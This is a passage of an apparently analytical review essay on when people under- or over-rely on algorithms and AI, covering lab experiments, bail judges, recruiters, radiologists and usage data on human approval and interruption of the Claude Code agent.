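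Job applicants can be wary of algorithms too. In *Aversion to hiring algorithms*, Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler (2022) had participants work on paid tasks and then choose either a human manager or an algorithm to decide whether to hire them or another worker. In the basic version of the experiment, workers chose the manager more often. They could not make the hiring decision themselves, so a wish to keep control does not easily explain their choice.

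This appears to contradict Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf's hiring experiment, where people were more willing to delegate to the AI. The most likely explanation is that their participants were making decisions, while those in the other experiment were subject to them. In Freisinger and Schneider's study of a fictional layoff, cited by Hüholt and Szech, people affected by the decision also favoured a human decision-maker in some circumstances. But the two hiring experiments used different tasks and different participants, so the contrast between them is only suggestive.

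Other people's reactions can discourage or encourage delegation to machines. Hüholt and Szech cite one experiment in which observers rewarded people less for delegating to a machine than to a person, and another in which observers punished them less for it when the outcome was bad. So a manager who expects blame may have reason to prefer an algorithm, even if her staff would rather deal with her.

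### Control or distrust?

The evidence suggests that when people are making their own decisions and have not seen the algorithm fail, their reluctance to delegate to it is mainly a reluctance to give up control rather than distrust of algorithms. In the 2025 experiments, participants turned down human agents even more often than AI agents. In Logg and colleagues' experiment, the preference for an algorithm weakened when people could rely on themselves instead. The general taste for control that Freundt and colleagues measured would contribute to this reluctance, as would overconfidence.

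Distrust of algorithms does seem to matter in at least two situations. The first is after people have seen an algorithm make mistakes. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants then turned against it even when the alternative was a stranger. The second is when people will be affected by somebody else's decision, as the workers were in the hiring experiment. Distrust may also matter in questions of taste. Logg and colleagues cite studies in which people relied more on friends than on recommendation software for books, films and jokes, although the friends may simply have known their tastes better.

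Surveys cannot easily separate the two explanations. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI, giving each person nine scenarios, each from a different area of life. People who trusted the AI agent more wanted it to do more, while those who thought automation would make a task less fulfilling wanted it to do less. In their written answers, participants often wanted the AI to do much of the work while they kept some involvement, oversight or the final say. Trust and control both seem to matter, but the survey asked only about hypothetical AI agents, so it does not show whether people would want the final say just as much over a human assistant.

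None of the findings above gives the rates of both errors with both kinds of advisor. The shapes experiments do not provide this comparison, because they tested supposedly human advisors and algorithms in separate studies.

### What a decisive experiment would vary

The experiment would need to describe the same advisor as a person or an algorithm, at random. It could do this without deception, because the algorithms in the 2017 experiment drew their choices from a pool of past decisions, and Logg and colleagues showed that the same advice can truthfully be described either way. Participants would see the same success rates and fees under both descriptions. The advisor would be worth more than their own choice on half the trials and less on the other half, so that both errors could occur equally often.

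A second set of participants would have to delegate to either the human or the algorithm. If people object only to giving up control, the two descriptions should produce the same error rates and indifference points, and this second set should have no preference between the advisors. If people also distrust algorithms, they should demand more from the algorithm before delegating to it, and should choose the human when they have to delegate.

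The researchers should also vary whether participants have seen the advisor make mistakes, because the 2015 results suggest that algorithms will lose their appeal once participants see them err. Running the experiment in more than one domain, and having some participants make the decision while others are affected by it, would show whether the contrast between the two hiring experiments is real. Asking participants how accurate they think they are would separate overconfidence from a preference for control.

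Adding a random draw between the two available options as a third kind of delegate would help explain any remaining reluctance, much as the coin toss did for Freundt and colleagues. On trials where her own choice is no better than chance, someone who dislikes only losing control should resist the draw as much as she would resist an equally accurate human or algorithm.

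## When does the imbalance shrink or reverse?

Whether the advisor is a person or an algorithm seems to matter less than the conditions under which people delegate. Participants in the 2017 experiment rarely handed over a decision they should have kept, but they could see how good each advisor was, delegating saved them almost no work, and their choices affected only themselves. Under other conditions, people have handed over far more of the decisions they should have kept, about half of them in one experiment.

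### Seeing the answer before deciding

In the quiz tournament described earlier, Gor and colleagues measured delegation and advice-taking in the same 23 experienced players, who formed nine teams and used 16 AI systems over 24 matches. On the questions where teams took advice, they made few mistakes of either kind. According to the paper, they failed to switch to a right answer on 3.9% of the occasions when they could have, and gave up a right answer for a wrong one on 1.7%. Under-reliance was a little more than twice as common as over-reliance, a much smaller imbalance than in 2017.

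The true imbalance may be even smaller, because the paper's denominators are inconsistent. Gor and colleagues count 998 opportunities for under-reliance and 666 for over-reliance. These total 1,664, but teams gave only 1,440 answers, and a first answer cannot be both right and wrong. The error counts seem more reliable, because all the breakdowns in the paper imply 39 cases of under-reliance and 11 of over-reliance.

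Teams' first answers were wrong about 824 times, and at least one AI gave the right answer on about 553 of those occasions. Teams made 39 under-reliance errors, a rate of between 5% and 7%. The exact figure is unclear because the paper also counts occasions when the right answer appeared only in an AI's explanation. Both AIs agreed with the team's right answer in at least 359 of the 666 cases counted as opportunities for over-reliance, so there was no wrong advice to accept in those cases. Leaving them out raises the rate of over-reliance to about 3.6%.

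The averages also hide large differences between situations. The table uses the paper's denominators, with the number of errors calculated from its percentages.

| Situation | Under-reliance | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Team confident in its first answer | 30 of 178 (16.9%) | 8 of 632 (1.3%) |
| Team unsure | 9 of 820 (1.1%) | 3 of 34 (8.8%) |
| At least one AI agreed with the first answer | 20 of 31 (64.5%) | 3 of 604 (0.5%) |
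| No AI agreed with the first answer | 19 of 967 (2.0%) | 8 of 62 (12.9%) |

Confident teams mostly under-relied on the AIs, while unsure teams were more likely to over-rely, although three errors in 34 cases is weak evidence. Whether an AI agreed with the team mattered even more. Teams usually kept a wrong answer when one AI supported it and the other gave the right one. They gave up a right answer about one time in eight when no AI supported it.

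Gor and colleagues attribute the stubbornness to confirmation bias. But a team would also make both mistakes if it followed the majority of three opinions, its own and the two AIs', and that rule is not foolish for people whose first answers were right only 42.8% of the time.

### Accepting answers uncritically

The tournament results change a lot under the traditional definition of over-reliance, which counts anyone who ends up following wrong advice. In about half of all cases, the team had no first answer or was not confident in it. Teams then adopted an AI's answer 96.3% of the time, and the AI was right in 73.4% of these cases. They therefore accepted roughly 190 wrong answers, nearly five times the 39 cases of under-reliance.

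Few of these acceptances were bad decisions. A team with no answer of its own had little to lose, since the rules penalised wrong answers when a player buzzed in but apparently not on questions that teams discussed. Teams also became more selective. When the AIs disagreed and one was right, teams picked the right one 27.1% of the time early in the tournament and 75.0% later.

The same readiness to accept an answer is more dangerous when a wrong answer does more harm than no answer. Gor and colleagues cite a study by Gaube and colleagues (2021) in which physicians changed correct diagnoses to match an AI's suggestions. This is over-reliance even by the narrower definition, and researchers often explain such results by automation bias. Gor and colleagues also cite a review by Hemmer and colleagues (2025), which found that under-reliance was more common overall but depended on context.

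The tournament's rules may have limited over-reliance by making teams commit to an answer first. In the re-arrest experiment described earlier, committing first was associated with a lower reliance loss. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) instead showed people the AI's suggestions before they answered. The participants, recruited online, saw the two answers that OpenAI's GPT-5-mini rated most likely, each with a brief explanation. The questions ranged from specialist knowledge to spotting deception, and the researchers chose 191 on which the model was least confident.

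On the 122 questions kept for the final test, people without help were right 28.4% of the time, and people who saw the AI's suggestions were right 38.3% of the time. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the second increase was not statistically significant. The suggestions helped people use good answers but did not clearly help them catch bad ones.

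It also did not make them measurably worse when the AI was wrong, whereas simply copying its first choice would be expected to. But the average could hide over-reliance, because some people may have dropped a right answer for a wrong suggestion while others benefited from the AI's correct second suggestion. Participants gave no answer before they saw the suggestions, so it is impossible to tell how many people were in each group.

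The AI alone was right 37.7% of the time, and people with help did better by less than one question in 122. On these questions, someone content to delegate would have gained almost nothing by reading the suggestions and deciding for herself.

### An AI that acts unless someone stops it

On the tournament's other questions, an AI could answer for the whole team unless the players had muted it, and a wrong answer could lose the team five points and its chance to answer. In one match, an AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the correct answer was Christ, and its team muted it immediately.

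Gor and colleagues compared about 150 decisions to mute an AI with the best possible timing, worked out afterwards from the full match. Teams muted the AI too late (a failure to retain agency) 73% of the time, too early (a failure to delegate) 18% of the time, and at the best moment 9% of the time. By this count, failure to retain agency was about four times as common as failure to delegate, the reverse of the 2017 result.

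The difference may disappear if we count questions instead of decisions. The early decisions to mute came 9.8 questions too soon on average, almost half a match. Averaged over all decisions to mute, that is about 1.8 wrongly kept questions per decision (18% × 9.8). The late decisions would have to be 2.4 questions late on average to produce as many wrongly delegated questions. Gor and colleagues report only that the late decisions were off by less than the early ones.

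They also state that teams muted 3.4 questions too early on average, but this is incompatible with their other figures. Even if the late decisions were barely late, the average would be at most 1.8 questions too early.

Muting also looks late partly because it is judged in hindsight. Suppose an AI answers three questions correctly and then starts making mistakes. With perfect foresight, the team would mute it before the fourth question. Even a sensible team that mutes the AI right after its first wrong answer is one question late. Teams also could not unmute an AI for the rest of the match, so a team that was unsure about one had a good reason to wait.

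Teams generally used muting well despite the poor timing. Eight of the nine teams earned more points than they would have by leaving their AIs active, and teams captured 79% of the gain possible with perfect timing. The exception was a strong team that muted too readily.

The two parts of the tournament probably produced opposite errors because doing nothing had opposite effects. Teams that did nothing after seeing advice kept their own answer, and their most common error was keeping one they should have changed. When an AI was active, doing nothing left it in charge, and the most common error was leaving it there too long. Participants in the shapes task had no such default, so inertia cannot explain why they kept so many decisions. It could explain why people who are reluctant to hand over a decision are also slow to take one back.

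Gor and colleagues did not vary the default, so this is an inference. A direct test would start some teams with the AI muted and let them activate it. If inertia is the cause, those teams should mostly activate good AIs too late.

### Delegating to save work

Choosing a shape takes no effort, but a worker who lets an AI write a report may save hours, and somebody else may bear most of the cost if the report is wrong. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who decides whether to delegate a task and how hard to check the result. If she finds a mistake, she redoes the task herself. Her chance of success when she delegates is:

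chance of success = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *q* × *w*

Here *a* is the AI's accuracy, *w* is her own, and *q* is the chance that she notices a mistake if the AI makes one. She chooses whatever gives her the highest payoff:

worker's payoff = benefit × chance of success − loss × chance of failure − cost of effort

The institution's payoff has the same form, but the institution may gain more from success, lose more from failure and bear only part of the cost of her effort.

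In the paper's main numerical example, the worker is right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Success is worth 8 to the worker and 14 to the institution, while failure costs them 6 and 12. The institution bears 30% of the cost of effort. Suppose doing the task costs the worker 4, using the AI costs nothing, and a thorough check costs 1 but catches only 29% of the AI's mistakes because the worker is poor at checking.

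| What the worker does | Chance of success | Her payoff | Institution's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the task herself | 75% | 0.5 | 6.3 |
| Delegates without checking | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Delegates and checks thoroughly | 72.5% | 2.75 | 6.4 |

She delegates without checking, although the institution would prefer either of the other options. She knows that the AI is less accurate than she is, so she has not misjudged it. Delegating is right given her own payoffs, but it is a failure to retain agency given the institution's.

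A colleague who is better at checking would behave differently. If she could catch 53% of the AI's mistakes with a check that subtracted about 0.57 from her payoff, she would succeed 79% of the time. Her own payoff would be 3.7 and the institution's 8.1, so both would be better off than if she did the task herself. Huang and colleagues find that a small difference in checking ability can abruptly change what a worker does. A more accurate AI can also make the institution worse off, because it leads some workers to delegate too much.

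In the model, the imbalance can reverse without overconfidence, automation bias or any other error of judgment. The payoffs are illustrative, so they can't be used to estimate how often this happens. A worker who enjoyed doing the task, or who feared being blamed for the AI's mistakes, might keep it even if delegating saved effort.

### Paying to avoid a choice

Freer, Friedman and Weidenholzer (2026) found in *Motives for Delegating Financial Decisions* that many people were willing to delegate decisions even when this could not help them. In their first experiment, 589 online investors each made three sets of five choices between lotteries. They could delegate the last choice in each set to one of five earlier participants. The fee was 10p for some investors and £1 for others, charged only if that set was drawn to determine their pay, a one-in-three chance.

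In the easiest set, an investor chose between a lottery on a coin toss and the same lottery with heads and tails swapped. No delegate can make this choice better than the investor, so by the payoff benchmark, paying one is always a failure to retain agency, and failure to delegate is impossible. Yet the regression estimates imply that about 49% of investors delegated at a fee of 10p, and 32% at £1, when they saw ratings of the delegates' skill and appetite for risk but not their past earnings.

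In the hardest set, investors divided their money among several lotteries. They often chose a poor mix, so delegation could help. But Freer and colleagues calculated that no investor in the £1 group lost more than 39p through poor choices, so delegating could not save them enough to cover the fee. The estimates imply that between 43% and 55% of investors were still willing to pay it, depending on what they knew about the delegates.

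Saving effort explains little of this. In a second experiment, 200 investors had to make each choice themselves before deciding whether to replace it with a delegate's. They delegated less often than comparable investors in the first experiment, by about seven percentage points, but the difference was not significant at the 5% level. About 41% were still willing to pay £1 to replace the mix they had just chosen. The two experiments took place more than two years apart, so the comparison is not randomised.

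Freer and colleagues attribute delegation of the easiest choice to *blame shifting*, meaning any wish to avoid making a decision or being responsible for it. They infer this motive largely by ruling out others, which is also how the control premium was inferred in 2017. Confusion seems unlikely, because investors who answered every comprehension question correctly at the first attempt delegated about as often. But a menu of five rated delegates may have suggested to investors that delegates were useful. Investors also chose their delegate, so they may have felt they still had a say.

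These results are hard to reconcile with those of Freundt and colleagues, who found that only a minority would pay to avoid choosing between two lotteries they liked equally. One difference is that Freundt and colleagues' participants could not pick their delegate. Another is that the 10p fee cost an investor only about 3p on average, so even a slight dislike of choosing could have made the fee seem worth paying. Neither difference explains why so many investors would risk £1.

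### Poor evidence about the delegate

Participants in the shapes task could see when an advisor was bad. The investors had to judge delegates from indirect evidence, and Freer and colleagues varied which evidence the investors saw. The two delegates with the highest past earnings had low ratings for decision quality. Their high earnings came mostly from luck, and the instructions warned that earnings were a poor guide to skill.

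When investors saw earnings but not quality ratings, more than 90% of those who delegated chose one of these two. When they saw quality but not earnings, more than 90% chose one of the three highly rated delegates. When they saw both, they split about evenly.

Past earnings also affected whether investors delegated at all, which matters here because choosing the worse delegate is not itself a failure to retain agency. When earnings were hidden, raising the fee from 10p to £1 cut delegation of the easiest choice by 17 percentage points. When investors saw earnings without quality ratings, the estimated delegation rate for that choice was 42% at the low fee and 44% at the high one. Displayed earnings of £2.50 to £8.50 may have made a £1 fee look small, although a delegate's past luck could not benefit the investor.

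Many outcomes are better evidence than a few, but people may learn from them too slowly. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, asked 240 people to check grammar, plan trips and answer questions about pictures with what appeared to be a single AI. The researchers had scripted it to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. On each of ten trials per task, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer, then saw whether the AI was right and estimated its chance of being right next time.

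Biswas and colleagues compared these estimates with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

ideal change in belief = (outcome − current belief) ÷ (weight of the initial belief + number of outcomes seen)

The outcome is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. A weight of 10 means someone holds her initial belief as firmly as if she had already seen ten outcomes. On average, participants changed their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as much as the formula implies.

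Slow learning can cause either error. Suppose a person who gets half the grammar questions right starts out believing the AI gets 60% right, and gives that belief as much weight as 10 observed answers. After seeing the AI get three answers right and seven wrong, she should lower her estimate to 45% and stop delegating. If she lowers it only half as far, to 52.5%, she wrongly keeps delegating.

Suppose another person gets 60% of the picture questions right and starts by believing that the AI gets 40%. After seeing the AI answer nine questions correctly and one incorrectly, she should raise her estimate to 65% and delegate. If she raises it only half as much, to 52.5%, she wrongly keeps the decisions.

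Participants also carried beliefs about the AI from one task to the next. A belief that was ten points higher at the end of one task predicted an initial belief about three points higher in the next, although the AI's accuracy on one task did not predict its accuracy on another. People will therefore tend to delegate too much when they move from a task where the AI is strong to one where it is weak, and too little when they move the other way.

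The estimates imply that a ten-point rise in a participant's belief about the AI's accuracy increased her odds of delegating by about 21%, while a ten-point rise in her confidence in herself reduced them by about 14%. These analyses don't cover how often people made each error, so the link between beliefs and the two errors is an inference.

Slow learning might help explain why quiz teams muted failing AIs too late. It fits less easily with Dietvorst and colleagues' finding that people turn against an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Both could be true if people overreact to mistakes and underreact to successes, because averaging all outcomes would hide the difference.

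### Deciding for other people

Being responsible for others seems to slightly reduce failures to delegate. In *Deciding for others alters metacognition leading to responsibility aversion* (Bao, Edelson and Hare, 2026), participants got to know each other in groups of four, then judged which of two circles contained more dots. On some trials, a correct answer earned money only for the participant, and on others it earned the same amount for each member of her group.

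Participants were equally accurate whether or not the others' money was at stake, but they were less confident when it was. Feedback showing that they did equally well in both cases did not remove the difference in confidence. Quadrupling the participants' own stakes did not lower their confidence, so the cause was probably responsibility rather than the larger sum.

In another version, 117 participants could hand the decision to a panel of human experts, and the screen showed whether the panel was right 90% or 70% of the time. Participants delegated more often to the 90% panel when their group's money was at stake, but the effect was small and would raise a 50% delegation rate to about 53%. Responsibility for the group's money made no detectable difference to how often they delegated to the 70% panel.

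This pattern suggests that the extra delegation was mostly sensible. Responsibility did not also increase delegation to the weaker panel, which it should have done if it made people hand over decisions regardless of who took them. Bao and colleagues found that the drop in confidence alone could explain the increase, without any change in how much people liked delegating.

Responsibility for others' money weakened the usual imbalance but did not reverse it. On average, participants still kept more decisions than their own confidence justified, and earned less as a result. Overconfidence cannot explain this, because in the version of the dots task without a delegation option, they underestimated their accuracy even when deciding only for themselves.

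The experiment may understate the effect of responsibility in other settings. Participants always shared in their group's winnings, so they had no reason to neglect the decision, and the experts had no interests of their own. At the end, the experimenters told each group how accurate its members had been on the trials they decided themselves, so participants could protect their reputations by delegating hard trials. This may have raised delegation in both conditions, but it cannot easily explain the difference between them, because it applied equally to trials that affected only the participant's own pay.

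### Which conditions predict which error?

The evidence for these conditions varies greatly in strength. Some comes from experiments that changed one condition and held the others constant, and some from comparisons between studies with different tasks and participants.

| Condition | Likely effect on errors | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The AI acts unless stopped | More failures to retain agency | Inferred from the quiz tournament, where every team had the same default |
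| Delegating saves effort | More failures to retain agency, judged by the institution's payoffs | Theory from Huang and colleagues; the second investor experiment suggests a small effect |
| People see the AI's answer before giving their own | Better use of right answers, with no clear improvement in catching wrong ones | Comparison with unassisted people by Xu and colleagues, who did not measure over-reliance |
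| The decision affects other people | Slightly fewer failures to delegate | Direct test by Bao and colleagues, with human experts |
| Misleading evidence of competence | Worse choice of delegate, and more failures to retain agency when the fee is high | Direct test by Freer and colleagues, with human delegates |
| Outdated beliefs about the AI | Either error, depending on whether the belief is too high or too low | Beliefs measured directly by Biswas and colleagues; the effect on errors inferred |

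Only the quiz tournament, the top-two-answers study and the belief experiment involved AI, or what participants believed was AI. Responsibility and misleading evidence may affect delegation differently when the delegate is a program. For example, people may find it harder to blame a program than a human adviser, which would give those who want to shift blame less reason to delegate to it.

No experiment combined several of these conditions, although they often occur together. An AI that is active by default may also save its user a lot of work and give confident answers that she has little time to check. These conditions would all push her towards delegating too much, but their joint effect could be smaller or larger than the sum of their separate effects. A strong wish to decide for herself would push her the other way.

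## What do records from real work show?

Most of the evidence so far comes from people playing for small prizes. At work, judges, recruiters and doctors often see an algorithm's recommendation and can override it, and their employers may have records of thousands of such decisions. Overrides are easy to count in these records, but errors are much harder to count because a record normally contains the outcome of only one of the two options.

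A court finds out whether a defendant will turn up only if the judge releases him before trial, so if she detains him against an algorithm's recommendation, nobody can find out whether he would have turned up. Similarly, a recruiter never sees how well a rejected applicant would have done the job.

Professionals may also have information that the algorithm doesn't. A doctor may be right to override a program because the patient has just told her about a symptom that is not in his file.

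### Why the override rate is a poor guide

Suppose Carla and Dan are doctors at different clinics. For each of 100 patients, an algorithm recommends either treating the patient or not, and one of the two choices is right.

| | Carla | Dan |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations | 60 | 90 |
| Overrides | 40 | 5 |
| Overrides that corrected a mistake | 30 | 1 |
| Overrides that introduced a mistake | 10 | 4 |
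| Correct final decisions | 80 | 87 |

Carla overrides her algorithm eight times as often as Dan overrides his, and this helps her patients by raising the number of correct decisions from 60 to 80. Dan's overrides lowered his total, which would have been 90 if he had never overridden. His low override rate doesn't mean that he trusts the algorithm at the right times, since he accepted nine of its ten mistakes. Comparing their final accuracy is also misleading, since Dan makes more correct decisions than Carla only because his algorithm is better.

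A log of overrides would contain only the 40 and the 5. Telling the two doctors apart would require knowing what would have happened if they had followed the recommendations they rejected. Researchers have found partial solutions.

### Recruiters and a job test

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms filling low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants answered an online questionnaire, and an algorithm fitted to earlier workers' performance rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Recruiters saw the rating but could hire whomever they preferred. The data cover about 91,000 people hired by 445 recruiters after testing began.

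Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a recruiter hired someone while an applicant with a better rating went unhired. On average, recruiters made 22% of the possible exceptions. The researchers judged the hires mainly by how long they stayed, because turnover was expensive for these firms. The median worker left after 99 days, and spent the first several weeks of that time in paid training.

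Among recruiters at the same location with similar applicants, those whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired workers who stayed about 6% less time. If recruiters had made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, those who made more exceptions should have hired better workers. They do not seem to have been accepting shorter employment in exchange for higher productivity, because in the six firms that supplied figures for output per hour, recruiters who made more exceptions did not hire more productive workers.

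The data include hires but not job offers, so a recruiter who hired a yellow applicant after every green one declined an offer would appear to have overruled the test. The result held when the researchers looked only at pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely to have happened.

Some applicants whom recruiters passed over got the job in a later month, so their time in the job can be compared with that of the applicants hired ahead of them. Green applicants hired late stayed about 4% longer than the yellow applicants hired ahead of them, though this estimate is too imprecise to rule out no difference. The gap was clearer when the applicant hired first was red. Green applicants hired later stayed about 14% longer than the red ones, and yellow applicants about 12% longer. Most rejected applicants never got the job, so how long they would have stayed is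 unknown.

Recruiters in this study probably overruled the test too often. Never overruling it might still have been a mistake, because the recruiters who made few exceptions may have chosen them well. The test dates from 2015 or earlier, and a modern one might be better or worse at predicting who will stay.

### Judges and a risk score

Comparing recruiters' judgment is difficult because their applicants may differ too. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, largely avoided this problem by studying a court that assigned cases to judges almost at random. They analysed 37,855 bail cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city in the US between October 2016 and March 2020.

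An algorithm recommended whether to release or detain each defendant. It added up points for facts such as age and previous convictions, but predicted misconduct about as well as a more sophisticated machine-learning model. Judges overrode it in 18% of cases. They released 54% of the defendants it recommended detaining, and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing.

The law told judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again, so the researchers had a clear standard for a good decision. They asked what would have happened if each judge had released the same share of defendants but had chosen those with the lowest risk scores. They couldn't just compare judges' misconduct rates, because a lenient judge releases riskier people and so will see more misconduct than a strict one.

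The judge had detained some of those low-scoring defendants, so their outcomes were missing. Angelova and colleagues estimated those outcomes from the decisions of other judges. Suppose that when judges release 80% of defendants with low scores, 10% of those released commit misconduct, and when judges release 90%, 11% do. If the trend continues, 12% would commit misconduct if a judge released everyone. Because the judges had similar defendants, the trend reflects whom they chose to release.

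By this method, overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges chose their overrides no better than chance.

These figures depend heavily on the random assignment. Without it, the researchers would have had to guess how the detained defendants would have behaved if released. Assuming that all of them would have stayed out of trouble implies that 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm, while assuming that all of them would have offended implies that none did. With random assignment, the main assumption is that the trend continues as release rates approach 100%. The researchers tried several ways of extending the trend and got similar results.

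The skilled judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for similar-looking defendants, so the court could not have identified them from override rates. They seem to have made better use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources when setting bail, while the less skilled judges said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges also reacted more to recent events. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they detained more low-risk defendants, with no detectable improvement in misconduct rates.

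Judges in this court generally decided from a written report, before a hearing that usually lasted less than five minutes. Judges who question defendants at length might learn more facts that the algorithm lacks, and have better reasons to override it.

Results from other professions are mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite Abaluck and colleagues (2021), who found that most departures from guidelines for treating atrial fibrillation, a heart condition, had no measurable justification. They also cite Finkelstein and colleagues (2022), who found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients, perhaps because they know when a guideline does not apply. In child welfare, there is some evidence that caseworkers' overrides of risk scores improved accuracy and reduced racial disparities.

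The studies of recruiters and judges both suggest that under-reliance is common in real work and leads to worse outcomes. But neither counts how often people accepted a recommendation they should have rejected, as Dan did nine times, so they can't show which error was more frequent.

### Radiologists and an X-ray model

Researchers can avoid missing outcomes by giving professionals old cases and grading every answer against the same standard. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, paid 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from past patients. Depending on the X-ray, the radiologists also saw an AI's estimate of how likely various conditions were, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither. The researchers compared the participants' answers with the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, because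 no definitive test exists for most of these conditions.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its estimates did not make them more accurate on average. Their answers moved towards the AI's and improved when it was very confident, but got worse when it was uncertain. Clinical history, which the AI lacked, did make them more accurate.

Agarwal and colleagues found two mistakes that together account for this pattern. Radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight compared with their own reading, and they treated the two as independent opinions. For example, a radiologist might suspect pneumonia because of a faint shadow, and the AI might rate pneumonia as likely because of the same shadow. The AI's agreement then adds little evidence, but the radiologist becomes much more certain. In the researchers' model, the first mistake alone would only have reduced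 the benefit of the AI's help, while the second can make its advice harmful.

The researchers then worked out who should handle each case, given the AI's estimate and the cost of a radiologist's time. Most cases were best left to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who could see the AI's estimate. If radiologists correctly combined the AI's estimate with their own judgment, it would be best to have them handle many more cases with the AI's help.

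This calculation gives a benchmark for optimal delegation in professional work, but not delegation error rates, because the radiologists never chose which cases to hand over. The split between humans and AI is also out of date, since the AI was a 2019 model and a more accurate one would probably take over more cases.

### Approving, interrupting and leaving agents alone

AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, leave detailed records of how much work people hand over to them. These records are much less useful for judging whether people should have handed it over, because nobody knows how the work would have turned out otherwise.

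The largest published records come from Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. By default, it asks the user's permission before each action, but the user can let it approve its own actions and can interrupt it at any time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people who signed up after 19 September 2025 used these options. According to Blockchain News, new users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between one instruction and the next.

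Once someone has switched off permission requests, interrupting is the main way left to stop an action. Experienced users may therefore interrupt more, even though they hand over more work, because they supervise in a different way rather than more closely. They may also take on harder tasks, in which the agent goes wrong more often.

The comparison may not show how an ordinary user changes with experience, either. The study appeared in February 2026, so anyone who signed up after 19 September and reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. People who use the agent this heavily may have been more willing to delegate from the start, while those who disliked it may have given up after a few sessions.

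When Claude Code asks for permission, users nearly always give it. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports an approval rate of 93%. *Starting from a 97% Approval Rate* (2026) reports 97% for single commands and contrasts this with how users respond to a plan for a whole task. Both are second-hand accounts of Anthropic's data.

Careful users would also have a high approval rate if the agent rarely made mistakes, so such figures don't prove that users have stopped paying attention. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 30 are harmful, and two users each reject 30 requests, giving both an approval rate of 97%. If one rejects exactly the harmful requests and the other rejects requests at random, the first catches all 30 harmful requests and the second catches about one.

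Anthropic suspects that users delegate too little. The longest turns, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. They lengthened steadily instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that people were learning to use autonomy that the models could already handle. Most turns were much shorter, with a median of about 45 seconds according to jc-aiwiki.

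The study, as reprinted by The Greek Courier, also compares these times with an estimate by METR, which tests AI systems, that models could complete tasks that take a person about five hours. The two figures measure different things, as the study points out. An agent may need only minutes for a task that takes a person five hours. METR's estimate is also for tasks that a model completes half the time, and a user may have good reason to supervise an agent that fails that often.

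The default may also matter. If inertia made the quiz players mute failing AIs too late, it should make Claude Code's users delegate too late, because they approve actions themselves until they choose to automate approval. The gradual rise in automatic approval is consistent with this, but it could equally reflect users sensibly watching a new tool before trusting it.

### Who decides, and who succeeds

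Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines which decisions people handed over in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI system read each session, listed the important decisions and judged who had made them. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and about 20% of those about how to do it.

The AI system also rated how much each user seemed to know about the task. Claude took about five actions per instruction from a typical novice and about 12 per instruction from an expert. Much of this difference comes from the kind of work experts do. When Anthropic adjusted for the type and value of the task, the user's occupation, the month and the kind of model, each step up the five-point scale went with 9% more actions. That compounds to about 41% more over the four steps from novice to expert,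 compared with about 140% before the adjustment.

Users with more expertise also did better. About 15% of novices' sessions ended with firm evidence of success, such as passing tests, compared with 28% to 33% of sessions by users of intermediate or greater expertise. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code written 19% of the time, while other users did so 5% to 7% of the time.

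We can't conclude from these figures that experts know when to delegate. The AI system judged both expertise and success from the same conversation, and one sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. A session that went badly could therefore have made its user look less expert. Anthropic also did not observe whether anyone used the finished work, or how users would have done without the agent. A novice who succeeded 15% of the time with Claude may still have been right to delegate if she would have succeeded only 5% of the time alone.

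### What people want to hand over and what they do

Outside programming, there is more evidence about what people would like to delegate than about what they actually delegate. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, the survey mentioned earlier, asked how much of a task people would want an AI to do if the AI could do the whole task. They wanted it to do the entire task in 15.0% of answers, "a lot" in 25.8% and none of it in 16.0%. Answers varied widely by task. People wanted no AI help in 31.8% of answers about mental health and emotional support, but in only 10.4% of those about travel.

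The written answers give only limited support to the survey's conclusion that people want to keep oversight or the final say. About 48% asked the AI to do the task or produce the result itself, while 8.8% explicitly asked to review, approve or override what it did. The question didn't mention approval, so more people may have wanted it without thinking to ask. Most participants liked AI and considered themselves knowledgeable about it, so the wider public might want to delegate less.

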